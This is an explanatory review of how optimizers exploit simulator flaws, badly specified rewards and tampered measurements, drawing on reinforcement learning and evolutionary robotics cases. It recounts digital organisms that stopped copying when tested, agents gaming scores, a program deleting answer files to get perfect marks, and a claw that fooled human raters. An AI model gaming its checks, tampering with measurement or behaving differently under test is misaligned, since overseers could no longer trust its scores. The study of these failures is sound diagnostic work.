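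This "box surfing" worked because the simulator applied the movement force directly to the agent, whether or not the agent was on the ground, without applying an opposite force to anything else. Grabbing the box tied it to the agent, so the force moved both. In reality, a person standing on a box can't drive it along by pulling at it, because the forward pull on the box comes with an equal backward pull on the person.

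The flaw changed the behaviour of both teams. The hiders, whom it put at a disadvantage, responded by learning to lock all the boxes before they built their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

The hiders also found that they could push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle and send it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that this abused MuJoCo's contact physics. The quoted explanation does not identify the exact error, but a contact solver that lets bodies overlap slightly might push one of them out on the wrong side. According to Packt Hub, the seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

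Box surfing took far more searching to find than Sims's exploits. A typical run of his system tested about 300 creatures in each of 50 to 100 generations, or at most about 30,000 tests. Box surfing appeared after more than 10,000 times as many episodes. The amount of experience used for each update, normally a batch of 64,000 short pieces of play, also mattered. In OpenAI's post about the project, runs with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached the earlier stage of locking the ramps in the episodes allotted to them, so training only at that scale would have given no reason to suspect that boxes could be surfed.

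### Organisms that stopped copying in the test environment

Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. An organism could run faster, and so copy itself faster, by performing certain tasks on its inputs. Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates without also getting faster. The system therefore tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

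Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They appeared slower than their parents in the test, so the system kept them, but they copied themselves faster in the main environment. The organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested. Among the mutants that copied faster in the main environment, the system deleted those that also copied faster on the test inputs and kept those that happened to stall.

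Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved that performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. If it passed, it could copy itself faster in the main environment. This is another case of selection among noisy scores, and testing each mutant many times would have caught most of these organisms.

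Ofria eventually solved the problem by measuring copying rates in the main environment. He tracked them along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's first problem differs from simulator exploitation. Sims's swimmers twitched the same way whenever the simulator ran them, and the simulator calculated the wrong result. Ofria's test correctly measured how fast the organisms copied themselves during the test, but they behaved differently outside it. More accurate physics would not help in such a case. If observations in a test differ in any consistent way from those in use, a policy can earn a test score that does not reflect how it acts in use.

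### How researchers collected the cases

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to mailing lists and received 90 submissions. The revised version of their paper contains 32 of them. The accounts come from the researchers involved, and Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked.

Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and 10 from published papers, interviews and posts. They advertised for anecdotes on social media and through their own networks, and contacted researchers they thought might have one. An appendix gives the source of each. They mostly leave out demonstrations staged to see whether a model will misbehave, and concentrate on surprises that came up during other research. Lehman and Clune co-wrote both collections, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

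Only some of the stories concern simulator flaws. Dharna and colleagues classify six of their 26 stories under weaknesses in the environment, and one of those is about a language model that persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Many stories in the first collection are about art, biology or unexpected useful designs.

The cases are good evidence that exploits happen, since one well-documented example is enough to show that. They also show that the problem occurs across programs and methods. The flaws were in research simulators, a widely used physics engine and a commercial game engine, and the optimizers included evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. The collections also include exploits in the games StarCraft II and Q*bert and in a learned simulator of Doom.

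Dharna and colleagues argue that similar exploits recur under different optimizers. Their main examples are creatures that fall over to gain speed and robots that move without using their feet. These exploits result more from loosely specified tasks than from wrong physics. The evidence that exploits of physics errors recur is weaker, because different optimizers exploited different errors in different engines.

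### Why the cases give no rate

These collections don't show how often exploits occur. Both calls were for surprises, so people whose simulators had given no trouble had nothing to send. Neither collection includes a count of the projects that could have produced a report. Ninety submissions could come from a field where one project in ten has met an exploit, or from one where only one in a thousand has.

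Selection biases these reports in two directions. Authors choose striking stories, which makes the typical exploit look more dramatic than it probably is, but they can report only exploits that someone noticed. People became suspicious of Feldt's aircraft because the scores were too good, and of Punch's atoms because the answer was physically impossible. If a contact error made a simulated robot walk 5% faster, its designers might think they had found a better gait.

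Researchers also leave many exploits they do notice out of their papers. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. If a team finds an exploit, fixes the simulator and trains again, the paper may never mention it. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, since a score alone does not show how an agent achieved it.

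Errors that hurt the agent come to light differently, for example when they slow training. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control a simulated robot arm when evolution suddenly took five times as long. The slowdown revealed that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The networks had found another way to reach distant targets, by turning the elbow away and whipping it back so that its inertia turned the whole arm.

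The fact that no agent has yet exploited a simulator is weak evidence that it has no exploitable flaws. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts by eating a monster that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters appear as random other characters. When one appeared as the Oracle, the program that checked for success accepted it, although the agent had not gone down to the levels where the Oracle lives. Earlier algorithms tested on this task had not found the trick. The researchers suspected that their method, which used a language model to reward signs of progress, explored the game more thoroughly.

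Details can also change in retelling. In early versions of hide-and-seek, some hiders ran away endlessly behind an object they were carrying. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders carried a wall and always won. Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's post says that hiders learned to run off with a box "in rare cases", and Baker and colleagues also mention boxes. The accounts agree that the behaviour occurred, but a reader relying on only one of them could badly misjudge how common it was.

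Other researchers can check some of the cases. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers a video with outtakes of his creatures cheating in unexpected ways. Baker and colleagues released the code for their environments. Their graphs of the six stages of play average three independent training runs, which is some evidence that the sequence of strategies was not a fluke of one run, though all three used the same simulator.

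The collections and OpenAI's post offer only practitioners' impressions of how often agents exploit simulators. OpenAI writes that agents exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways "quite often". Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their algorithms surprise them. A survey would at least include people with nothing to report, although it would still depend on what respondents noticed and remembered.

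In a newer case, OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, first by imitating videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. Because of a glitch, an agent could select an item in the recipe book, close the inventory at the right moment and make the item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The item was useless but still earned a reward. An agent that started from a model trained on a broad range of human play learned the glitch and never progressed to making a pickaxe. One that started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games did not get stuck this way. The researchers think it already had a stronger habit of crafting basic tools properly, and those tools led to larger rewards later.

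## Telling simulator exploitation from a badly specified reward

An optimizer can also earn a high score for unwanted behaviour in a simulator whose dynamics are correct, if the reward is misspecified. The Minecraft glitch was part of the game the agents were supposed to play, so a more faithful copy of the game would have contained it too. The problem was the reward, which agents received when an item appeared in their inventory, whether or not they had crafted it.

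Many writers call both faults "reward hacking". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists side by side a simulated claw that fooled a human observer and a virtual body that used a simulator bug to scoot along instead of walking. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into flawed rewards and flawed environments, but they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". A simple test often makes the boundary much clearer.

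### Two faults and a test

The expected return depends on both the dynamics $P$ and the reward $R$, so write it as $J(\pi; P, R)$. Let $R^*$ be the reward that would express exactly what the designer wants, on the same scale as $R$. The simulated score can then exceed the policy's real worth for two reasons:

$$J(\pi; P_{\text{sim}}, R) - J(\pi; P_{\text{real}}, R^*) = \underbrace{J(\pi; P_{\text{sim}}, R) - J(\pi; P_{\text{real}}, R)}_{\text{wrong dynamics}} + \underbrace{J(\pi; P_{\text{real}}, R) - J(\pi; P_{\text{real}}, R^*)}_{\text{wrong reward}}.$$

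The "wrong dynamics" term is the transfer loss. The "wrong reward" term is the amount by which the behaviour's reward in the real environment exceeds its true value there. One policy can have both faults.

Researchers can distinguish simulator exploitation from a badly specified reward by running the same policy under the true dynamics, without retraining, and scoring it with the same reward. If the score collapses, the policy depended on the simulator's dynamics; if the score holds and people still don't want the behaviour, the reward was misspecified. The reward has to stay the same because a drop could otherwise come from the change in scoring. Liu and colleagues therefore define the sim-to-real gap with one metric for both settings. Using the same reward can be hard on a robot that lacks the sensors the simulated reward relied on.

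The "wrong reward" term is harder to measure because it requires knowing $R^*$. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments where they could compare the training reward with the true reward. More capable agents often earned more training reward and less true reward. Outside such experiments, people usually have to watch what the agent does.

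### Honest policies that also lose their score

A collapse in score does not by itself prove exploitation, because a policy that exploits no flaw can also lose its score if it is fragile. Suppose a walking policy earns 100 in simulation but 20 on the real robot, where the floor is more slippery. The engineers correct the simulated friction and train again, and the new policy earns 95. The original simulator overstated the achievable score only slightly, and the old policy failed because it was too finely tuned to the wrong friction.

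Now suppose another policy also earns 100 in simulation and 20 on the robot, but earns the 100 by swinging its shin through its thigh. When the engineers turn on the missing collision check and retrain, the best policy they can find earns 60, so the other 40 points came from the flaw. The transfer loss is 80 in both examples, but retraining in a corrected simulator shows the difference between them. That difference is one of degree, since the first policy also gained about 5 points from having too much grip.

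If the simulated score is higher than any real policy could achieve, as with the impossible speeds of Sims's twitching swimmers, the score alone shows that the simulator has an error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate faults in a debugging table. When a policy does something impossible, it suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behavior. If a fixed list of commands also makes the shin pass through the thigh, the simulator is at fault, no matter how fragile the trained policy is.

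Engineers can also test whether the simulator predicts the failure. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* did this by giving learned simulators the true history leading up to falls in the physics engine. The single-network simulators predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies may also have been fragile, but these simulators clearly failed to predict most of the falls.

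### Falling creatures and circling boats

Before his creatures learned to walk, Sims rewarded them for their average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, some adding a somersault to travel further. This strategy works even if the simulated physics is correct. When a uniform body 5 metres tall topples sideways, its centre moves about 2.5 metres horizontally, an average of 0.25 metres a second over its life. A body twice as tall would average twice that speed. Sims solved the problem by letting the creatures settle at the start of each simulation before rewarding any movement.

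Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, tried to evolve jumping. Krcah first rewarded the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then rewarded the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new creatures were very tall and improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

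Nobody has run the test on these bodies because nobody has built them. But a real tower would also be tall and a real pole would also topple, so ordinary mechanics suggests that they would keep most of their score. Krcah would have got the same somersaults with a better physics engine, because the fault was in the rewards.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a clear case of a badly specified reward. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. The agent was trained on the game itself, so $P_{\text{sim}}$ and $P_{\text{real}}$ are the same and the transfer loss is zero.

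*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which recreates the boat race on a small grid, offers an explanation: the reward is not "potential-shaped". A potential-shaped reward pays for progress and takes the payment back when the agent undoes it. Leaving out discounting, a move from state $s$ to $s'$ earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ measures progress. For a loop through states $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the total is

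$$[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + [\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_3)] = 0.$$

Circling would therefore earn nothing, while the targets in the lagoon give points on every lap. Dharna and colleagues note that the agent would probably not have circled with a different layout of targets. A reward can be adequate on one course and badly wrong on another, but the agent really earns its score on both.

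### When the answer depends on the target

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle. Its designers clearly misspecified the reward when they based it on damage to enemies' health or shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of killing the enemies.

Another exploit from the same benchmark is harder to classify. In early experiments without the damage reward, scores rose and training seemed to be going well. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over and fought for them quite competently.

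The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues therefore class the case as a flaw in the environment, and write that it would have been reward hacking if the researchers had penalized the agents instead. But the choice of repair is a poor guide to where the flaw lies, because Sims could have stopped the twitching swimmers by penalizing fast twitches without correcting the faulty method that computed their motion.

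The test gives a firmer answer once we specify what the benchmark stands for. If it stands for the game exactly as programmed, the agents will win there too, and the fault lies in the reward, which counts a victory no matter who did the fighting. If it stands for battles in which nobody will take over the fighting for the agents, their scores will collapse, which means they have exploited the simulator.

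The same question arises with the Atari game Q\*bert. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train agents that found two bugs in the game. One agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, which earned points and left it with as many lives as before, and it repeated this until time ran out. Another finished the first level in a particular sequence, and the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent collected nearly a million points, compared with a previous record of around 24,000.

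If the aim is the highest score in this version of the game, the record is genuine and nothing went wrong. If the aim is to play as the designers intended, the reward is misspecified. Using the bugs would count as simulator exploitation only if this version were a substitute for a version without them.

The Q\*bert result also shows how fragile a policy can be even when the dynamics don't change. The best policy averaged 263,242 points over 30 episodes, with a standard deviation of 433,050. If a fraction $p$ of episodes earn $M$ points and the rest earn almost nothing, the mean is $pM$ and the standard deviation is $M\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. These match the reported figures when $p$ is about 0.27 and $M$ is about 976,000, so the exploit probably worked in about 8 of the 30 episodes. Each episode began with a random wait of up to 30 steps, and that small change in timing was apparently enough to make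 the exploit fail. A single run under the true dynamics could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

### A circuit that became a radio

An optimizer can find loopholes without any simulator. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. An evolutionary algorithm set the switches connecting the transistors, and the researchers scored each circuit on real hardware. The target frequency $f_{\text{target}}$ was 25 kHz. For circuits with an output above 60 Hz, the fitness was

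$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big),$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest frequencies sampled, and $k$ a constant. Circuits below 60 Hz earned only $a$. Layzell had found that oscillation almost never arose by chance, so the formula rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started.

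Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits with high fitness did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring equipment sampled each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

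The physics was real, so the score was valid and the reward was at fault. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions the radio alongside the CoastRunners boat as an example of optimizing a proxy. But the laboratory was also a substitute for the other places where people might use the circuit, and the circuit would have lost its signal in a room without computers.

Some of the genuine oscillators also had this weakness. One kind stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them. These circuits did what the designers wanted, but only under the conditions in the room where they evolved.

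### Tampering with the measurement

GenProg repairs programs by evolution, changing their code and favouring the versions that pass more tests. When researchers used it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The tests checked the order correctly, but they should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

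In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found no files, so the competing programs got perfect scores too.

This is best treated as a third kind of fault. Matching the correct answers was a reasonable thing to reward, but the program had changed what the scoring code could read. A score is often $R(m(s))$, where $m(s)$ is a measurement of the state $s$, and the agent can alter $m$ without improving $s$. Researchers can tell the faults apart by running the programs again. If they restore and protect the answer files, the broken programs lose their perfect scores, but the program that returns an empty list still passes the original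 sorting tests even when those are protected.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a deliberately simple example. An agent earns a reward for each tomato it sees as watered, and standing on one square changes the agent's observations so that every tomato looks watered. The agent can collect the maximum reward by staying there. A separate performance function, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

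The claw that fooled a human observer is close to this kind. Researchers trained it from the judgements of people who watched video clips, and it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The people were judging the right thing, but the camera angle made it hard to see whether the claw had grasped the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

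### When the simulator also computes success

One objection is that these distinctions no longer hold when the same program computes both what happens and how well the agent did, as in Punch's carbon model. Liu and colleagues also note that a delayed or badly executed action can change the reward an agent receives, so an error in one part of the system may show up in another.

The objection has a mathematical version. A proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns any case of exploitation into a case of reward hacking. Suppose policy $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ in the simulator but loses to it in reality. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the simulator, with later visits counting for less. Keep the simulator's dynamics and define a new reward

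$$R'(s,a) = d_{\pi'}(s,a) - d_{\pi}(s,a).$$

The return of $\pi'$ under this reward exceeds that of $\pi$ by

$$\sum_{s,a} R'(s,a)\big(d_{\pi'}(s,a) - d_{\pi}(s,a)\big) = \sum_{s,a}\big(d_{\pi'}(s,a) - d_{\pi}(s,a)\big)^2 > 0.$$

Changing only the reward therefore makes the two policies rank in the same order in simulation as in reality. An engineer could say that the fault was in the reward, not the physics.

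This is a weak reason to give up the distinction. To construct $R'$, the engineer must already know which two policies the simulator ranks wrongly, and the new reward has nothing to do with the task and may rank every other pair badly. The conversion also doesn't work in reverse. Suppose one reward gives 1 for every left turn and another gives 1 for every right turn, whatever the state. A policy that always turns left is best under the first reward and worst under the second. No change to the dynamics can produce this reversal, because the policy turns left every time whatever the physics.

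The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Sims needed a better integration method for the swimmers and a better reward for the creatures that fell over, and neither change would have fixed the other problem. The deleted answer files needed protection. Engineers can sometimes compensate for a simulator flaw by changing the reward, for instance by penalizing agents that leave the arena through a hole in the simulated wall. But the hole is still there, and they will need another penalty when an agent finds a new use for it. With a program like the carbon model, they can still ask whether it gives the wrong energy for an arrangement of atoms or whether low energy was the wrong goal.

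### What to expect from real trials

If a policy exploits the simulator's dynamics, real trials should expose it, and a few may be enough when the score drops a lot. In the shin and thigh example, it drops from 100 to 20. The engineers won't be able to tell at first whether the policy is exploiting the simulator or is just fragile, but they will know not to trust the simulated score.

A misspecified reward gives no such warning, because the policy can get the same high score in reality. A team that looks only at the score will take this as confirmation that the policy works. More accurate physics in the simulator may even help the unwanted behaviour transfer. Pan and colleagues found capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and its true reward dropped sharply. A team that tracks only the training reward could miss such a change, so it also needs a separate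 measure of task performance or a person watching what the agent does.

For tampering, the result of a real trial depends on whether the agent can affect what the scoring instrument records. A real claw could also appear to grasp an object when filmed by a single camera, but a second camera to the side would show the gap between them.

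## Experiments with noise in evolutionary robotics

If a controller exploits flaws in the simulator, a trial on a real robot reveals this only after the search is over. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex looked for ways to prevent the search from selecting such controllers. They added randomness to their simulators, reasoning that a controller can't rely on a detail that keeps changing. The method worked on several real robots, but controllers sometimes evolved to exploit the randomness itself.

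### One robot and three levels of noise

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) compared controllers evolved with different amounts of simulated noise. Many roboticists distrusted simulation at the time. The paper quotes Rodney Brooks, who thought it a "near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones. Husbands and Harvey had suggested adding more noise than the real robot has, since a controller that copes with the extra uncertainty might also cope with the simulator's errors.

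The robot was the Khepera, which Jakobi later used for the maze. The researchers measured how its wheels and sensors behaved and fitted equations to the results. For example, they computed each infrared reading by tracing ten rays from the sensor to the nearest objects:

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \cos\theta_i \left(\frac{a}{d_i^2} + b\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the distance along ray $i$, $\theta_i$ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The simulator had no noise, noise with the standard deviation they had measured on the robot, or noise with twice that standard deviation.

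One task was for the robot to drive fast and straight around a 50 cm square arena containing four cardboard cylinders, and the other was to approach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena. The researchers ran evolution five times for each task at each of three noise levels, making 30 runs. Each run used 1,000 evaluations, and each evaluation averaged the scores from two 20-second trials.

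They then put the evolved controllers on the real robot and gave each one two marks out of ten. One mark was for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and the other for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The averages were:

| Task | Simulated noise | Quality in simulation | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
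| Obstacle avoidance | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise, set at the measured level, gave the closest match in both tasks. Across the two tasks, the match averaged 7.9 with this noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with double the measured level.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Each average covers only five controllers, and the people who built the simulator gave the marks. They do not report scoring the controllers without knowing the noise level, so their expectations may have influenced the marks. The low average for light seeking with doubled noise is also due largely to one controller with a mark of 2, since the other four average 6.25.

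A good match also doesn't mean that the robot did the task well. One light-seeker got 10 for its match with reality but only 5 for quality.

### Relying on too little noise or too much

The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One controller evolved without noise avoided obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which kept it looping around the simulated room without a collision. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and hit obstacles on the side where its network did not respond to them.

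The light-seeker with the mark of 2 had the opposite problem. It used two light sensors, one on each side, and each drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light barely reached either sensor. The network sorted sensor readings into bands, and these readings usually stayed in the lowest band, which produced no forward movement. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings into a higher band at once, and the robot moved forward. This rarely happened on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

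A made-up threshold shows how much the noise level could matter. Suppose a reading has to rise two standard deviations of real noise above its average to leave the lowest band. If the noise is normally distributed and independent in the two sensors, and the robot takes ten readings a second, both sensors will cross the threshold together about once every three minutes. If the noise is doubled, this will happen about once every four seconds, or five times in a 20-second trial.

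This is simulator exploitation, although the extra noise was meant to prevent it. Jakobi and colleagues concluded that the noise level has to be right. They found only inconclusive evidence that noise can mask a simulator's other errors, and they expected careful modelling to become impractical for robots with more complicated sensors and surroundings.

### The base set and the implementation aspects

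Two years later, Jakobi proposed a method that did not require careful modelling. He observed that a simulator has to be accurate only about the things a controller uses. The designer therefore models only a base set, the interactions between robot and environment that the behaviour depends on. For a robot that follows walls, the base set might include how its sensors respond to a wall and how its wheels respond to commands.

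A program has to fill in everything outside the base set, and a controller may come to depend on whatever the designer puts there. Jakobi calls these features, which have no counterpart in reality, implementation aspects. They can be hard to spot. For example, a designer may know that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points at a dark wall, and write a program that always returns 7. The range is part of the base set, but the constant 7 is an implementation aspect.

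A controller needs two properties to transfer. It has to be "base set exclusive", which means that it uses nothing but the base set, and "base set robust", which means that it tolerates the errors in how the simulator models the base set. Jakobi's method aims to produce both:

1. Choose a base set sufficient for the behaviour and build a simulator that includes it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, by enough that controllers can't score reliably unless they ignore it.
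3. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial, by enough to cover the simulator's errors but not so much that no good controller evolves.

Jakobi named this the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis. He argued that controllers that evolve to score reliably in such a simulator will work on the robot, however crude the simulator is. He used the term "minimal simulation" for a simulator whose base set is small and easy to model.

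He judged success by whether the robot reliably did the task. Unlike the 1995 scoring, his test did not require the robot's real behaviour to resemble its simulated behaviour, because a minimal simulation may contain nothing comparable to measure.

### Why the variation has to come between trials

The doubled noise used in 1995 varied from moment to moment, but its level was the same in every trial, so a controller could rely on it as it could on any fixed feature of the simulation. Jakobi therefore recommends keeping realistic noise within each trial and varying its level between trials, along with the other uncertain features.

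This works because a controller's fitness is its average score over several trials. Suppose a controller scores 100 in trials with heavy noise and 20 in the others, while a rival scores 80 in all of them. If every trial has heavy noise, the first controller wins. If half of them do, it averages 60 and loses. It wins only if more than three quarters of the trials have heavy noise.

The size of the advantage matters too. If heavy noise let a controller score 200 instead of 100, the controller would beat its rival even if only a little over a third of the trials had heavy noise. The designer therefore has to make a very useful feature much less reliable than a slightly useful one.

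Variation between trials also fails if all the versions share a flaw that agents can exploit. For example, changing the time step from trial to trial would not stop Sims's swimmers from gaining energy by twitching, because the simple Euler method behind that exploit adds energy to a swinging part at every step length. If a part swings ten times a second, its energy grows about sevenfold each second with a step of 0.5 milliseconds, and more than 2,000-fold with a step of 2 milliseconds. Twitching would help in every trial, so it would keep being selected. Jakobi acknowledges this limitation, but argues that with enough variation it is much easier to evolve agents that ignore a feature than agents that use it reliably.

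Noise within trials can still be useful. *Crossing the Gap* (2020), a comparison of methods on real robots, found that applying random forces during simulation worked at least as well as randomizing the full range of simulator parameters, possibly because random pushes put the robot in many unplanned states from which it has to learn to recover. Jakobi's argument shows that a controller can come to depend on steady noise, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

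### A maze made from two corridors

Jakobi first tried the method on the T-shaped maze, where the Khepera had to turn towards the side where it had earlier seen a light. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze they detect the same things as they would in an endless straight corridor. The base set consisted of the robot's movement, the infrared response to straight corridor walls, and the difference between bright and ordinary light.

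The simulated robot drove down one corridor and passed the light. After a set distance, the program moved the robot to the middle of a second corridor and turned it 90 degrees to face the wall. From there it could go left or right, as at a real junction. A real robot would have the opening of the first corridor behind it, but the simulated robot had a solid wall there. Jakobi treated that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, so when it came within range, the sensors returned high values in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

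Two look-up tables did most of the work. One held 36 pairs of numbers giving the robot's sideways and forward movement for each direction it might face. The other held 80 distances, for eight sensors at ten orientations in a corridor 20 cm wide. An infrared sensor responds to objects across an arc, not just straight ahead, so Jakobi shortened each straight-line distance $d$, in centimetres, to

$$10 + \frac{d - 10}{3}.$$

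He chose the 3 "fairly arbitrarily", without careful measurement. The program scaled these distances to the robot's position and the corridor's width, then converted them to sensor readings with a linear formula.

At the start of each trial, the program drew new values for:

- the side the light came from
- the corridor width, from 13 to 23 cm
- the length of the first corridor, from 40 to 60 cm
- the length of the lit section, from 2 to 12 cm
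- the starting direction, up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead

It also varied the base set by adding an error of up to 1 cm per second to the wheel speeds, which made the robot veer when it should have gone straight, and by changing the distances at which the infrared sensors began to respond and reached their maximum.

Jakobi tested one evolved controller on the real robot, 20 times in each of three corridor widths. All 60 trials succeeded, including the 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, which was narrower than any in training. If the trials were independent, a controller with a true success rate of 95% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 60. The controller was probably very reliable, but testing one controller doesn't show how often others evolved in the same way would transfer to the real robot.

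### A camera under flickering lights

The next test used vision, which is much harder to simulate accurately. The Sussex gantry robot was a camera hanging from a frame, which moved it around an arena as if it were a small wheeled robot. The task was again to choose a white triangle over a white square, both on a black wall. When the researchers added "disco lights", lamps that switched on and off at different rates, the controllers evolved on the real gantry failed completely.

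Jakobi used ranges of brightness instead of modelling the lamps. Under almost all combinations of the lamps, a pixel showing the black wall had a brightness from 0 to 13, and a pixel showing a white shape had 14 or 15. The base set contained only these ranges and the robot's movement. How the brightness changed within a range was an implementation aspect. In some trials each pixel changed at random over time, in others it changed when the robot turned, and in others it stayed constant. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could take any value from 0 to 15, so they were useless to the controller.

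The real camera's mirror was warped and slightly misaligned, and the robot's motors slipped. To account for these faults, the program tilted the simulated view by 1 to 8 degrees in each trial, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm, and changed how quickly the robot sped up and slowed down.

Evolution ran for nearly 6,000 generations and took about 12 hours of computing. The same trials would have taken over three years on the gantry. The resulting controller turned on the spot until the triangle came into view, then drove towards it and corrected its course on the way. Under the flickering lamps, it succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. In one of the five failures, Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body blocked the light. In three others, the robot missed the triangle at first and ran out of time.

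This result is strong evidence that a crude simulator can produce a reliable controller for a real camera, but weaker evidence that evolving in the simulator worked better than evolving on the gantry, because Jakobi also changed the type of network. He had first tried the networks from the earlier experiment, but repeated runs produced none that scored reliably in the randomized simulator.

### An eight-legged robot without random variation

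*Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) applied the idea to an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long with sixteen motors. The robot had to walk forwards, turn away from objects on either side and back away from anything it bumped into. A full simulator would have had to model what happens when the legs collide or pull against each other, or when the robot's belly drags on the floor. None of this happens when the robot walks well, so Jakobi didn't model it.

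The program calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of its four legs:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i\, u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the leg's movement, positive when it would push the body forwards, and $c_i$ runs from 0 for a fully raised leg to 1 for a fully lowered one. Suppose two legs push forwards by 0.1 with $c_i = 0.8$, and two move 0.1 the other way to return to position with $c_i = 0.2$. The side's speed is then $0.08 + 0.08 - 0.02 - 0.02 = 0.12$.

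This is physically wrong, because a leg in the air can't slow the robot down by swinging. But the error lowers the score, and a controller can remove the error by lifting its returning legs higher. When the returning legs are fully raised and the pushing legs fully lowered, the speed is 0.2 and the formula describes how a real robot walks. Small penalties for being unbalanced or dragging the belly discouraged other unrealistic movements.

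Almost every run evolved good controllers in about 3,500 generations, which took 14 hours and simulated more than 11 weeks of robot time. Jakobi reports that the real robot walked, turned and backed away satisfactorily with these controllers, but he gives no trial counts. The robot had no sensors to record how its legs moved. Early on, a programming error applied the balance penalty more or less at random, and even the controllers that evolved with this error worked on the robot.

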